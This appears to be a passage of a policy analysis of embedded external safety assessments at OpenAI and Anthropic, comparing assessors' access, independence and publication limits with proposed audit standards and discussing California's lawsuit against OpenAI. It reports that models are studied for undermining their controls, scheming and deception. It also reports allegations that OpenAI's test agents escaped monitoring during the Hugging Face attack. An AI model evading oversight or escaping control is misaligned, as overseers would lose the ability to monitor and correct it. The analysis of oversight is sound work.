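| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, whether training encourages this, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
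| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, in order to find faults and fix them | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | METR sets its priorities within that run. The parties have not settled the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring. |
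| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour are good enough | Six weeks from early December, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 |

This is more time than OpenAI allowed the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Six people with four months should be able to read more of the evidence themselves.

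Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an assessor's terms. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, including the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts of earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected the assessment's conclusions.

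A disagreement about access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take it to executives and the SSC, and may also approach the committee directly. The SSC will receive the complete report without redactions. This partly fills a gap in the committee's resources by giving it findings from people whom OpenAI's management does not employ, though only on one subject for six weeks.

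*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can withhold material for technical reasons, for security or to protect its intellectual property. It has agreed not to hide data simply because they are unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). An assessor may find it hard to tell whether material is being withheld for a permitted reason or because it is unfavourable, since a training method that makes models deceptive could also be a trade secret. Publishing the refusals at least lets readers see which parts of the argument lack evidence.

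### Conflicts of interest and publication

OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods matter because assessors and developers recruit from the same small group of researchers, and an assessor who hopes OpenAI will hire him soon has a reason to write a lenient report.

Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. Some screening is unavoidable when visitors will handle unreleased models. But screening for conflicts of interest lets the company under review decide who is too conflicted to review it, and the staff who do the screening might see a researcher who has publicly criticised OpenAI as a security problem.

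The four organisations also differ in how close they are to OpenAI. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing and workspace. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before on training models not to scheme against their developers. That experience should help Apollo find faults, but it could also make Apollo slower to question methods it helped to study. Goodfire is closest because it will help OpenAI improve the models it examines, and a firm that helps to repair a model should not also certify it. thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

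OpenAI can ask the assessors to remove confidential information from their reports, and that information may include evidence for their conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

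Suppose Meridale had admitted an assessor on the same terms in January, and a tester had told him over lunch that the filter missed half of the dangerous requests. He could not publish this unless Meridale confirmed it or he repeated the test. Even if he repeated it, Transluce's terms would bar him from publishing while Tern was an internal model, which it would be until the day of its launch. The public could not learn of the problem from him in time to object. A board committee that received his full report in February could object in time, so these assessors can affect a launch mainly through the SSC.

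### What critics object to

Critics mainly complain that OpenAI promised more than it delivered. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Under Apollo's terms, if an assessor is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, the assessor must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.

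This limit could do more harm than the missing documents. OpenAI's list may not include the very employees who have serious complaints about their managers, and they would have to tell the company before explaining their complaints. The dismissals in October give them another reason to keep quiet. Korbak, one of the three researchers dismissed, calls Altman's promise an overpromise that the company wants to "quietly walk back".

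OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and seek official statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors will have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. Tying access to specific claims is reasonable for a narrow technical test, but it works less well for finding problems that nobody thought to include in the scope.

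OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, reported by Mother Jones, that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the footnote is OpenAI's own. METR wanted to survey broadly how models misbehave, and OpenAI has given it one training run. METR chooses what to investigate within that run, so it has more freedom than an assessor who has to follow the company's list of questions.

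thezvi makes a further objection, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will examine models and tests. They will not ask how often leadership overruled the Safety Advisory Group, or whether someone pressed a tester to soften a report. Transluce's planned follow-up comes closest, because it would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model. If that goes ahead, an outsider could follow a result like Meridale's router test from the laboratory to the chief executive and see what happened to it on the way.

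### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) describes embedded evaluators as people with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch models in training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to staff. They could also verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments. This role is much closer to a check on internal review than anything OpenAI's first four assessors will do. However, Anthropic was announcing intentions, and it acknowledged that many details were unsettled.

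Accenture, the consulting company Anthropic chose, is also its business partner. According to Tom's Guide, the two firms already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture helps companies and governments deploy AI, so one part of the firm may be recommending Anthropic's model, Claude, to a bank while another part looks for reasons to distrust it. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluations. This separates the evaluators somewhat from the consultants, but both work for a company that profits from good relations with Anthropic.

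Anthropic will also fund Accenture's work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic says it is funding the work directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture's own investment gives it a reason to protect its reputation if it wants to evaluate other developers, but also a reason to make those developers want it as an evaluator.

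Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR that it would fund itself. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A rule about payments would not cover such ties, which resemble the Stanford connections in the Oracle case.

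### How both compare with proposed audit standards

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed standards for auditing AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as rigorous checking by a third party with deep and secure access to information the company does not publish. They grade audits from level 1, a time-limited examination of a system, to level 4, continuous checking that could withstand the company's attempts to deceive the auditor. To protect the auditor's independence, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, terms that stop the company from shaping the audit, cooling-off periods, and payment methods that reduce the auditor's dependence on the company.

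More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed a simpler minimum in an open letter on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its choice. They wrote that a developer should not own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings.

| Standard | OpenAI's assessors | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
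| No other significant business with the developer | Transluce appears to pass. Goodfire is doubtful, because its work also serves OpenAI's researchers. | Fails, because of the joint business group. |
| No payment that depends on the findings | Transluce passes, since it takes no payment. | No sign of such a payment, but Anthropic funds the work directly. |
| Disclosure and cooling-off | OpenAI's protocols include both. | Anthropic announced neither with the partnership. |
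| The developer does not shape the work | Fails in part. OpenAI agrees the scope, decides on further access and approves Transluce's staff. | Unsettled when Anthropic announced the partnership. |
| Deep access | Deep on a few questions, but well short of an employee's. | Comparable to an employee's, if Anthropic does as it says. |

OpenAI has mostly chosen more independent assessors but given them less access, while Anthropic has promised wide access to a less independent one. Which approach is better depends on which risk is more worrying. An assessor with little access may miss a problem but can report those limits honestly, as Transluce and Apollo intend to do. An assessor with wide access and a commercial interest may find the problem but describe it too kindly, and readers would have no list of refused requests to warn them. Anthropic could fix this weakness by giving METR the same access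 as Accenture, because a second report would make it riskier for Accenture to leave something out.

These arrangements are also new, and the companies can change them. Either developer could end its programme without breaking any of the laws described above, unless it had promised outside assessment in its published framework.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

OpenAI announced its assessors in the same week that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor tests of increasingly powerful models, and that this failure created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. No court has ruled on these claims.

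OpenAI says it has worked extensively and transparently to understand and correct what its models did. It says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. But Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*.

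Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" and of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. He blames an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. These claims concern how well OpenAI monitored its tests. Neither news account describes a claim about whom the safety reviewers reported to or whether they were free to object. The outcome of the case could therefore depend on the quality of OpenAI's monitoring, whether or not its reviewers were independent.

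Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and with constant oversight, an allegation that could matter more for reviewers. If a court finds such assurances false and holds the company liable for them, statements about internal review will become riskier. A developer that called its safety committee independent while the chief executive controlled the members' bonuses would have to consider whether it could defend that word in court. SB 53 adds to this risk by forbidding large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A cautious company might respond by describing its reviewers in vaguer terms, which would be legal but would tell outsiders less.

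### What staff reviewers still have to negotiate

The OCC gives a bank's directors a say over the appointment, removal and pay of its chief risk executive, but the European code and the California and New York laws don't give directors the same say over a head of safety. A reviewer who wants her dismissal to require board approval has to get that into her contract, and she will have the most bargaining power before she takes the job.

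The laws also offer little help with ordinary disagreement. SB 53's anonymous channel suits an employee who thinks her company is breaking the law or risking a catastrophe. Meridale's head of safety thinks Tern should wait five weeks for a better filter. She has no wrongdoing to report, and anonymity wouldn't help her because everybody knows who wrote the advice. She needs a rule requiring that the chief executive answer her in writing before the launch and that the directors see both her advice and the answer. Meridale could put that rule in its published framework. SB 53 would then require the company to follow it, and the attorney general could seek a penalty if the chief executive launched without answering her.

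Staff reviewers will also need to know what they may tell an embedded assessor. A tester should not have to guess whether mentioning a failed test will get him fired. A developer could settle this before the assessors arrive by giving staff a written list of subjects they may discuss and promising not to punish anyone for answers on those subjects. The list would help most if it included the reviewers' own working conditions, such as how long they had for the last report and who read the draft first.
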